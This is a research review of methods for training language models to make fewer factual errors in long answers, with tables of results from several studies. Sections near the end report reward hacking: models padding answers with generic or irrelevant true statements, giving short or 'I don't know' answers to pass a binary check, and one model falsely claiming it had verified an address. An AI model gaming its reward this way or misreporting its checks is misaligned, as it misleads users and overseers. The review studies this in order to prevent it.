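If 14 of 20 answers are "1955" and six are "1953", the largest group's share gives a score of 0.70, and the sum of the squared shares gives 0.58. The sum of squares is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right if each answer's share equals its true probability of being correct. A biography's score is the average of its claims' scores.

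An ambiguous question can make the model's confidence look low for a fact it has learned. For example, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw answers about both the cello and basketball. Another version of the method needed less computation because it skipped the questions and resampled only the names in the text. For Llama 1's biographies, it reached a precision of 74.2%, compared with 81.9% for the version with questions.

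Both scores depend only on the question, so a biography that gives Ma's birth year as 1953 gets the same score for that claim as one that gives 1955. Biographies therefore rank higher if they keep to subjects on which the model answers consistently. This may explain why confidence-trained models made fewer correct claims in their biographies as well as fewer incorrect ones. Llama 1 made 3.8 fewer correct claims and 4.1 fewer incorrect claims per biography. On medical questions, where the prompt largely determines what the answer covers, the number of correct claims rose.

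GPT-4 rated the confidence-trained models more fluent than the starting model in 75% to 80% of comparisons, a far higher share than for the model trained on FActScore rankings. But confidence was a weaker signal for accuracy in three of the four comparisons above. For Llama 2, this may be partly because the 20 answers came from Llama 1, so the score measured another model's confidence.

### Why confidence cannot correct a confident error

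Suppose a model gives a false birth year, "1953", in 18 of its 20 attempts. That answer scores 0.90, while a true but obscure fact that the model recalls only half the time scores 0.50. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to discuss the birth year and less likely to mention the true fact, whereas training on scores from a check against Wikipedia would have the opposite effect.

Good calibration doesn't solve this problem, because 10% of the claims a well-calibrated model holds with 90% confidence are false, and the confidence score doesn't identify which ones. Training can remove low-confidence claims, but the errors that remain will tend to be high-confidence ones.

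Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, measured how far a model's judgement of its own answers can be trusted. They asked Llama 2 7B whether a proposed answer to a question was true, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. A correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one 79.8% of the time on common-sense questions. The rate was close to the 50% expected from guessing on medical exam questions (52.8%) and on TruthfulQA (51.3%), whose questions invite common misconceptions.

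The researchers also found that the model was overconfident. To improve its judgment, they had it answer about 82,000 questions several times each, compared its answers with known correct ones, and trained it to label its correct answers true and its incorrect answers false. Because they kept duplicate answers, the training data also reflected how often the model got each question right. After this training, the figure for TruthfulQA rose to 59.0% and the figure for medical questions rose to 60.4%.

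Finally, they used these judgements to rank answers for DPO. They also reran FactTune's confidence method for comparison. The table gives supported and unsupported claims per biography, with FActScore precision in brackets.

| Ranking method | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7 / 16.9 (30.7%) | 8.8 / 12.7 (40.5%) |
| FactTune's confidence score, rerun | 11.0 / 21.3 (30.9%) | 12.6 / 16.2 (42.7%) |
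| True-or-false judgement | 6.2 / 13.2 (31.3%) | 8.5 / 11.2 (42.7%) |
| Same, after training the judge | 8.5 / 13.5 (38.3%) | 12.1 / 14.4 (46.5%) |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with FactTune's confidence score made biographies longer and added about four errors to each, the reverse of the original result. They suggest this happened because they used too few training prompts. The untrained judge barely improved precision, and it lowered the share of truthful answers Llama 2 gave on TruthfulQA from 50.4% to 44.5%, though the model gave fewer uninformative answers. The trained judge raised the share from 50.4% to 55.1%.

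Zhang and colleagues say their method relies only on the model's internal knowledge. That is true when it ranks answers, but the judge's advantage comes from training on known correct answers. They also say they aim only to address cases where a model has the relevant knowledge but sometimes fails to express it. In those cases confidence can help, because it favours the answer the model usually gives over an occasional mistake.

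### FLAME: why better answers can make worse training data

In a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested whether training a model on answers more accurate than its own would reduce its errors. They gave the pre-trained model retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used these biographies to train the model to write without documents. All scores in their study omit the penalty for short answers.

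| Model and training data | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pre-trained model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-aided biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-aided biographies preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

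Training on the more accurate data produced the less accurate model, and the loss of accuracy was much greater with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training the model on facts it hadn't already learned. The model trained on retrieval-aided pairs made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 before training, and the added claims were false. It seems to have learned to include as much detail as if it had documents to draw on.

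*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with Llama 3.1 8B. Training on pairs in which only the preferred answer was written with a reference document lowered the model's factuality score from 49.2% to 39.4%, while training on ranked pairs of its unaided answers raised it to 77.5%. The paper suggests a different cause. Because the two answers in each pair came from different prompts, DPO may learn to tell them apart by features that have little to do with accuracy. Neither study separates this explanation from the one based on unknown facts. Both recommend letting the model write the two answers under the same conditions and using outside evidence only to rank them.

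### The full FLAME recipe

Because a chatbot has to do more than write biographies, Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 70B first sort its training instructions by whether they need a factual answer. This separates requests such as a history of coffee from creative ones such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon.

They started with 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. For instructions that needed facts, they replaced each human answer with ten written by the pre-trained model, which they prompted with five similar examples. They kept the human answers for the other instructions. This supervised fine-tuning stage was meant to teach the model to follow instructions without exposing it to unfamiliar facts.

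For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions. It then graded how well each answer followed its instruction, and these grades produced one set of pairs. For fact-based instructions, a separate checker also measured factual precision, and the answers with the highest and lowest precision formed a second type of pair. The researchers discarded any of these second pairs whose answers differed by more than half a point on the five-point scale for following instructions. Otherwise the model might have learned to prefer accurate answers that ignored the request.

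The next table shows the effect of each part. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 general instructions with those of the "instruction pairs only" model, which therefore scores 50% by definition. The last column covers the 241 of those instructions that needed factual answers. Each cell in the last two columns gives FActScore precision, then correct and incorrect claims.

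| Training | Win rate | Biographies | Factual instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.1% | 44.7% (21.1 / 26.8) | 38.6% (16.7 / 29.0) |
| + DPO, instruction pairs only | 50.0% | 42.3% (24.6 / 35.0) | 41.6% (22.9 / 34.6) |
| + DPO, factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% (19.8 / 23.9) | 48.2% (17.5 / 19.0) |
| + DPO, both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9% (23.7 / 30.3) | 45.0% (23.1 / 28.7) |
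| Full FLAME (both stages changed) | 51.2% | 47.9% (25.9 / 28.5) | 48.7% (24.1 / 25.5) |

Training on instruction pairs alone made the model much more helpful but added eight errors to the average biography, which became 22% longer. Training on factuality pairs alone removed errors, but the model lost about 59% of comparisons against the instruction-trained one. Training on both kinds kept the gain in helpfulness and recovered some of the lost precision. The full recipe did better still. Its precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher than with instruction pairs alone, and its win rate was slightly higher.

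Much of that benefit came from the first stage. Replacing the human answers raised biography precision to 49.5% before any DPO, and the final model's biography precision was slightly lower. The DPO stage mattered more on the factual instructions, where it raised precision from 41.4% to 48.7%.

The final model still made more errors per biography than the ordinary fine-tuned one, because it wrote more. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that none of their trained models beat the pre-trained model on biographies. Given five examples, the pre-trained model had a precision of 53.1%, with 15.3 correct and 13.5 incorrect claims per biography. On this task, FLAME prevented only part of the loss in accuracy caused by ordinary post-training.

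Sorting the instructions was important. When the researchers applied factuality pairs to every instruction, biographies became slightly more accurate, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Sorting individual sentences made the results worse, probably because the model too often misjudged which sentences needed checking. A single reward that added the two scores worked about as well as separate pairs. This suggested that online methods such as PPO, which optimise one number, could be used to train for both goals.

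Lin and colleagues also compared the models' biographies of a well-known actor and a little-known one. The final model wrote in detail about the well-known actor and only briefly about the little-known one, while the instruction-trained model gave a detailed but largely false account of the little-known actor. Lin and colleagues did not release FLAME's code, so other groups have to rebuild it from the description to check these results.

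### FactAlign: judging answers and sentences separately

DPO needs pairs, and a pair of long answers rarely differs in only one respect. *FactAlign* uses Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let $r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measure how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and let $z_0$ be the average drift of the model from its reference. Each answer then has a value

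$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_c\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\[2pt]\lambda_r\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ are weights for the two kinds of answer. Training raises the average value, so good answers become more likely relative to the general drift and bad ones less likely.

The same formula applies to single sentences. The sentence-level loss treats the question and all earlier sentences as the prompt, and the next sentence as the answer. A sentence is good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. The total loss is the answer-level loss plus twice the sentence-level loss, so training discourages a false sentence even inside a good answer.

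A whole answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. *FactAlign* uses this score instead of precision to discourage very short answers, but the threshold demands a lot of text. An answer without a single error needs at least 61 claims to pass, and one with a precision of 77% needs about 94. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 2B, began with a precision of 77% and an average of 67 claims, so the label strongly favoured its longer answers. (The paper's printed formula calculates recall from all claims, including false ones, but its reported scores fit the usual definition.)

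The researchers trained in three rounds, with new prompts and new answers from the latest model in each, which made the method partly online. They mixed in general preference data to preserve other abilities. The results on LongFact were:

| Model | F1@100 | Factual precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 82 → 107 |
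| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 |

Gemma's large gain came almost entirely from doubling its output. By these averages, its unsupported claims rose from about 15 to 28 per answer. Only Llama 3, which already wrote long answers, made fewer unsupported claims after training, about 29 per answer instead of 34. Amatya and colleagues later measured a smaller gain of 2.7 points for the released Llama 3 model in a paired test.

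Further experiments with Gemma tested what each component contributed. One round of training gave an F1@100 of 77.1, nearly ten points below the result after three rounds, and training longer on the same data made the model worse. Removing the sentence-level loss lowered the one-round score to 73.1 and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself and scored slightly below the starting model. Training on only the general data, which was ordinary preference data, raised F1@100 to 68.9 but lowered precision to 69.9%, more than seven points below the starting model, so the model became more informative but less accurate.

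### Mask-DPO: credit for each sentence

Ordinary DPO has the same difficulty with answers that mix true and false sentences. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so when DPO makes the better answer more likely, it also makes any false sentences in it more likely. It also makes the true sentences in the worse answer less likely. If the better answer has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the worse answer has four true and six false, DPO pushes six of the 20 sentences in the wrong direction.

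Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, leaves those sentences out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i\in\text{true}(y_w)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid\cdot)}-\beta\sum_{j\in\text{false}(y_l)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid\cdot)}\right)\right]$$

Each $s$ is a sentence, and the dot stands for the question and the sentences before $s$. The model now learns only from true sentences in the better answer and false ones in the worse answer. The masked sentences remain as context for later sentences.

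Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations on this kind of data, labelled every sentence. On test questions about other topics, the share of sentences ANAH-v2 accepted rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO on the same data reached 68.4%, so masking added about nine points.

However, ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data. On the same questions, the score from FActScore, which was not used in training, rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, and the benefit of masking was about two points. Both measures favour Mask-DPO, but its advantage is much smaller on FActScore.

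On biographies, a task absent from the training data, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. The model made 43% fewer claims overall and lost more than a quarter of the correct ones. In the same test, FactTune reached a precision of 38.0% and kept 15.9 correct claims. Evidently, a model can still learn to say less when training doesn't penalize true sentences in the worse answer.

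Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed what the model knows, and not only which answers it tends to give, but their result is also compatible with the simpler explanation that training made good answers more frequent. When they kept the best of up to 256 answers per question, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model, at 94.1% against 81.0%, whereas other researchers had found that such gaps close in mathematics. But the gap did narrow, from 23 points with one answer to 13 with 256. The best of 16 answers from the starting model scored 73.4%, more than a single answer from the trained model (70.7%). A score based on the share of correct sentences can also rise when answers leave out difficult details.

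### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar topics?

Nobody can train a model on every subject, so these methods are more valuable if their gains carry over to subjects the model wasn't trained on. Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on biographies and tested it on medical questions, and vice versa. Between a third and a half of the gain carried over. Biography precision rose by 2.2 points after medical training, compared with 4.7 after biography training. Medical precision rose by 1.6 points after biography training, compared with 4.8 after medical training.

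*FactAlign* found a similar result across topics within one type of question. It trained Gemma on 19 of LongFact's 38 topics. Compared with training on general data alone, this raised F1@100 by 7.0 points on those topics and by 4.0 on the other 19. Since the method mainly increased the number of claims, much of what carried over to the other topics may have been the habit of writing more.

Spreading the same number of training questions over more topics seems to help. When Gu and colleagues trained on a third of their data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Training on topics close to the test topics also worked better than training on distant ones (73.4% against 68.9%), but this held clearly only when they measured closeness with the model's internal representations. They suggest that a model confuses topics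 it represents as similar, so correcting one also corrects its neighbours. The evidence for that explanation is thin, because it comes from two models and one automatic grader.

The most demanding test of transfer comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*. They trained two chat models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, using DPO and four related algorithms, including KTO. Besides biographies, they tested the models on open-ended requests for information, on short factual questions, and on questions with a false premise. One of these asks why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his was the 1921 prize. The results for DPO were:

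| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (precision) | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
| Open-ended requests (precision) | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| Short questions (accuracy) | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |
| False premises (accuracy) | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → 56.0% |

Precision on open-ended requests rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and algorithm, by at most four points. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten. On the false-premise task, Llama 2 improved with every algorithm, while Llama 3 got worse with four of the five. Training on biographies thus improved other long answers only slightly, and it lowered some scores on less similar tasks.

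Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. Training might have changed the model too little outside biographies ("under-alignment") or taught it irrelevant habits ("over-alignment"). They checked whether the original model would have ranked each token in the trained model's text differently. Such shifts were about three times as common in biographies as in open-ended answers, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

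That conclusion fits the small gains on open-ended requests but doesn't explain the losses, since a 27-point drop in accuracy on false premises is a clear change in behaviour. The main token comparison used Llama 2 and didn't cover the short questions or the false premises, so irrelevant habits remain a plausible cause of the losses.

As a remedy, they added training pairs about single facts. They extracted claims from the biographies and asked the model several times whether each was true. When its answers were inconsistent, they paired the right answer with the wrong one. For Llama 3, adding about 2,000 of these pairs improved accuracy on short questions and false premises but lowered precision on open-ended requests, with all five algorithms. For Llama 2, precision on open-ended requests rose with all five algorithms.

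As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama 2's precision on biographies and open-ended requests soon stopped improving, and its accuracy on short questions fell sharply. Pairs with a large difference in FActScore were no better than pairs with a moderate one. By contrast, Gu and colleagues' model still gained about six points with each additional third of their data when that data covered new topics, although they tested it only on questions of the same kind.

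## What happened when the factuality score became the reward in online training?

In 2025, two groups used automatic fact-checking as the reward in online reinforcement learning for long answers. Their models made far fewer unsupported claims. But both groups found that a model rewarded for factual precision alone starts to fill its answers with true statements that do little to answer the question.

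Two research groups changed the reward in different ways. At Meta, Xilun Chen and colleagues kept a graded factuality score and added a reward for answers that a judge prefers to the starting model's. At the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the graded score with a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no error in the answer and 0 otherwise.

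### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Xilun Chen and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chatbot, and trained it to reason about what it knows before answering. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 training questions, such as how saltwater barriers protect freshwater aquifers. The starting model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, following two worked examples of careful reasoning. In one example, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the writer can't remember whether two or six people died at an earlier protest and decides to mention only "multiple casualties". The researchers used the most precise answer to each question for supervised fine-tuning and kept the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning.

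In that second stage, the model wrote four answers to each question, and each answer earned the reward

$$r(x,y)=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{I}\left[y\text{ is preferred to the starting model's answer}\right]$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. An answer in the wrong format scored −1.

The first term is almost the factual precision. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, and lowers the score of very short answers. A single true claim scores 0.5, ten score 0.91, and fifty score 0.98.

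The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds $0.67\lambda$, which is worth less than one percentage point of precision at $\lambda=0.01$ and almost seven at $\lambda=0.1$.

For the third term, the starting model compares the new answer with its own answer to the same question and picks the better one. Its instructions are to ignore length and not to check facts, because VeriScore already checks them. At $\mu=0.1$, the setting in the main experiment, winning this comparison adds as much to the reward as ten points of precision.

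VeriScore, which supplies $S$ and $T$, took about two minutes per answer because it ran most of its steps one after another. The researchers rewrote it to extract claims from all sentences at once, and to run the Google searches and verify the claims in parallel too. With eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 32 high-end graphics processors, the new version took less than five seconds per answer on average. Fact-checking therefore needed nearly as much hardware as the rest of the training, which ran on 40 processors.

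### Results on six benchmarks

The researchers evaluated their models with the original version of VeriScore, which uses different language models to extract and verify claims. GPT-4o compared each answer with the starting model's. These are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers:

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
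| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then offline DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then online GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Xilun Chen and colleagues present the online model as their main result. They trained it with $\lambda=0$, so its reward did not include the detail term. Compared with the starting model, it made 23% more supported claims per answer and about half as many unsupported ones (10.8 instead of 22.1).

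Precision rose by 19 to 33 points on every benchmark, but the number of supported claims rose much more on some benchmarks than on others. On LongFact, the average barely changed, from 36.8 to 37.2. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, it rose from 7.8 to 20.2, and precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 10.9 supported claims and 22.3% precision on the same questions. The trained model has only 8 billion parameters and is unlikely to contain more information about obscure subjects, so much of its gain probably came from making safer claims. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o chose the starting model's answers more often, in 53% of comparisons.

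Two sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both changes. The starting model gave a false founder and a made-up number of annual emergency visits. The trained model left these out and added the hospital's address and its role in the history of insulin coma therapy. It also added general remarks, such as that the hospital had adapted to the city's needs. In its reasoning, the model called the address correct because "I've verified it before", although it had no way to look anything up.

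### What each part of the reward contributed

The researchers repeated the online training with different weights. The first row is the starting model.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
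| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision alone made more supported claims than the starting model and many more than the fine-tuned model from which online training began. But GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. Xilun Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the facts in those answers had little to do with the question.

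Adding the detail reward improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The resulting model ranked first for precision and second for detail. The researchers found that it had raised both scores by making general statements that were correct but less relevant.

In one early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to talk about immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore doesn't check relevance, so the answer scored high for both precision and detail. The researchers point out that a model could go further and recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

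The relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. It worked less well when detail earned a larger reward. At $\lambda=0.1$, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model but again lost most of its comparisons.

These results also help separate the effect of online training from the effect of the reward. The researchers chose their DPO pairs by precision alone, and that model had a win rate of 37.8%. Online training on precision alone reached 43.5%, and adding the relevance reward raised this to 54.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement over DPO came from the added reward. Precision was within two points in all three cases, so online training did little to improve accuracy in this study.

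Xilun Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked any of these results, citing the cost, which Min and colleagues had put at about $4 per answer. They also warn that training against VeriScore may fit a model to the particular kinds of answers VeriScore scores highly. Using different language models for training and evaluation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both versions of VeriScore define a claim in the same way and rely on the same kind of search.

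### A pass-or-fail reward for the whole answer

Tong Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce false claims in a finished model without harming its other abilities. Their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, uses

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers took their training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose replies contained checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google using each original reply as the query and stored up to ten of the resulting web pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages. Qwen3-32B then read the passages and the whole answer and gave a single verdict. Because this method skips claim extraction, it processed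 answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

Under the verifier's instructions, leaving something out is not an error. A statement also passes if the retrieved passages neither confirm nor contradict it, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported. The difference is large because the searches in Song and colleagues' study left many claims unsettled and contradicted very few. The binary reward therefore doesn't penalize a model for stating a true but obscure fact. However, an answer of "I don't know" also passes, as does an invented detail that no retrieved passage contradicts.

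Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt. If only one answer passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, however close they came to being correct. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal on that prompt.

### Comparing the rewards on one model

Tong Chen and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that had already been fully post-trained. They tested its long answers on biographies and on WildHallucinations, questions about people, places and other things, many of them little known. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1 mini checked whether retrieved passages supported each one. The table shows the share of unsupported claims, the share of all short questions answered wrongly, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions in which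 a model judges the answers.

| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, general model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

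The general judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and training on its ratings made long answers less accurate, perhaps because the ratings depended little on factual accuracy. In one comparison, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

Both factuality rewards worked far better. On long answers the binary reward beat VeriScore by only three points, and almost all of that lead came from biographies. With the smaller Qwen3-4B the lead was nine points. If anything, the evaluation favoured VeriScore, because it used the same instructions for extracting and checking claims as the VeriScore reward. The evaluation was also stricter than the binary reward, since it counted a claim as correct only if it was supported, so the model had not just learned to make up details that the verifier couldn't contradict.

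The large difference on short questions comes mostly from abstention. The model trained with the binary reward declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a collection of simple questions about famous and obscure subjects.

Online training also had a much clearer advantage over DPO here than in the Meta study. Tong Chen and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to its fixed set of answers, where even the preferred answers contain errors. But the Meta study also used a fixed set of pairs, and DPO nearly matched online training there. The two studies used different models and questions, so the size of the advantage probably depends on the setup.

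On biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so almost all the dropped claims were incorrect. This change was more selective than in many offline experiments, though the model did not add correct information as the Meta model did. The shorter answers hardly affected the AlpacaEval win rate, which was 59.4% before training and 59.3% after, without the usual correction for length.

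### Effects on other abilities

Offline studies had rarely checked what factuality training does to skills such as mathematics and programming, and the Meta researchers tested only questions that call for long factual answers. Tong Chen and colleagues used ten benchmarks. In this test the model had to answer every question in PopQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so abstaining could not hide a loss of knowledge. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

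| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | General instructions | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| PopQA | Factual knowledge | 20.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| GPQA | Science knowledge | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 62.4 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
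| GSM8K | School mathematics | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Minerva | Advanced quantitative problems | 80.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 83.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| MBPP | Programming | 67.4 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| **Average** | | **61.6** | **59.6** | **62.2** |

Neither reward did much harm to knowledge, reasoning or programming. The researchers suggest this is because the training questions had little in common with mathematics and code. More than 80% of the total loss from training with VeriScore came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks on which a judge compares open-ended answers. Factuality training therefore seems more likely to make long answers less useful than to harm the model's other skills.

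The damage also depended on the model. With Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 38.4, a much smaller drop. The binary reward raised it to 43.0 but lowered the ten-benchmark average from 58.7 to 58.2.

These benchmarks are not a fully independent test, because the researchers also used them to decide when to stop training. They ended a run if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any benchmark. Most runs lasted about 2,000 steps, but they stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 because its scores were falling. The reported VeriScore model had still lost 23% on AlpacaEval. The results show that the binary reward can preserve other abilities when someone monitors them and stops training in time, but not what would happen with longer training.

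### How the models gamed the rewards

Off-topic and generic truths raise precision without removing any errors. Suppose an answer contains six true claims and four false ones, so its precision is 0.6. If the model adds ten safe statements, such as that a city has a rich history, precision rises to 16/20, or 0.8. The same ten statements also increase a reward for detail.

Tong Chen and colleagues saw both kinds of padding in models trained with VeriScore. Some answers contained correct but irrelevant information, and others replaced specific advice with trivially true, high-level statements. The Meta researchers had found the same pattern with another model and another version of the checker, so it is unlikely to be specific to one experiment.

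To find out which features of their reward mattered, the Washington researchers tried three variations on it:

- **VeriScore with a threshold:** an answer earned 1 if at least half of its claims had support, and 0 otherwise. The reward was still sensitive to the style of the answer, and general quality fell.
- **The share of claims not contradicted:** this ignored unsettled claims, as the binary reward does, but gave partial credit. The model learned to make correct statements that were less relevant.
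- **A rating from 0 to 10:** the same verifier graded the whole answer instead of passing or failing it. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly, a bias that had little to do with accuracy.

The thresholded version was also binary but still failed. Padding can raise an answer's score above the threshold of one half without correcting its errors. The researchers conclude that the reward must both judge the answer as a whole and be strictly pass or fail.

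### Does a binary reward resist gaming?

In the summary for non-specialists that accompanies the 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen and colleagues argue that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers."

The argument holds for padding. In the example above, the answer with four errors scores 0 both before and after the model adds ten safe statements. Small changes in wording also don't raise the score unless they change the verdict. To raise its reward, the model has to remove or correct its errors.

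However, it can remove them by saying less, and the researchers' own experiments contradict the claim about short answers. When they set the weight of the KL penalty to $\beta=0.001$, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. At $\beta=0.003$, it stayed informative. Only the KL penalty, which discourages drifting from the starting model, prevented this kind of reward hacking. Tong Chen and colleagues list 0.001 as the setting for their main 8-billion-parameter model, which kept its win rate, and 0.003 for the smaller one. The experiment may therefore have used the smaller model, but they don't say so. The safe value seems to depend on the model, so a developer has to find it by testing.

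The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical argument that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from the exact solution of the training objective, which multiplies an answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Every answer that passes has the same reward $r$, so their probabilities all rise by the same factor.

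Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible answers, of which the first three are valid:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ideal result as $\beta$ approaches 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Answer 2 is 2.2 times as likely as answer 1 before and after. Without a KL penalty, nothing would preserve this ratio, because a model that always gave answer 1 would earn the same full reward as the ideal mixture. In factuality training, a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would also earn full reward.

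A short answer has fewer chances to contain an error, so a model's error-free answers tend to be shorter than its answers overall. Even the ideal result, which preserves the mix of error-free answers, could therefore be a model that gives shorter answers.

Real training may also fail to reach the exact solution. In that solution, a passing answer's probability grows relative to a failing one's by a factor of $e^{1000}$ at $\beta=0.001$ and $e^{333}$ at $\beta=0.003$. Both settings should therefore eliminate failing answers almost completely and produce nearly the same model. In the experiment they produced very different models, so the exact solution is a poor predictor of what happens in practice.

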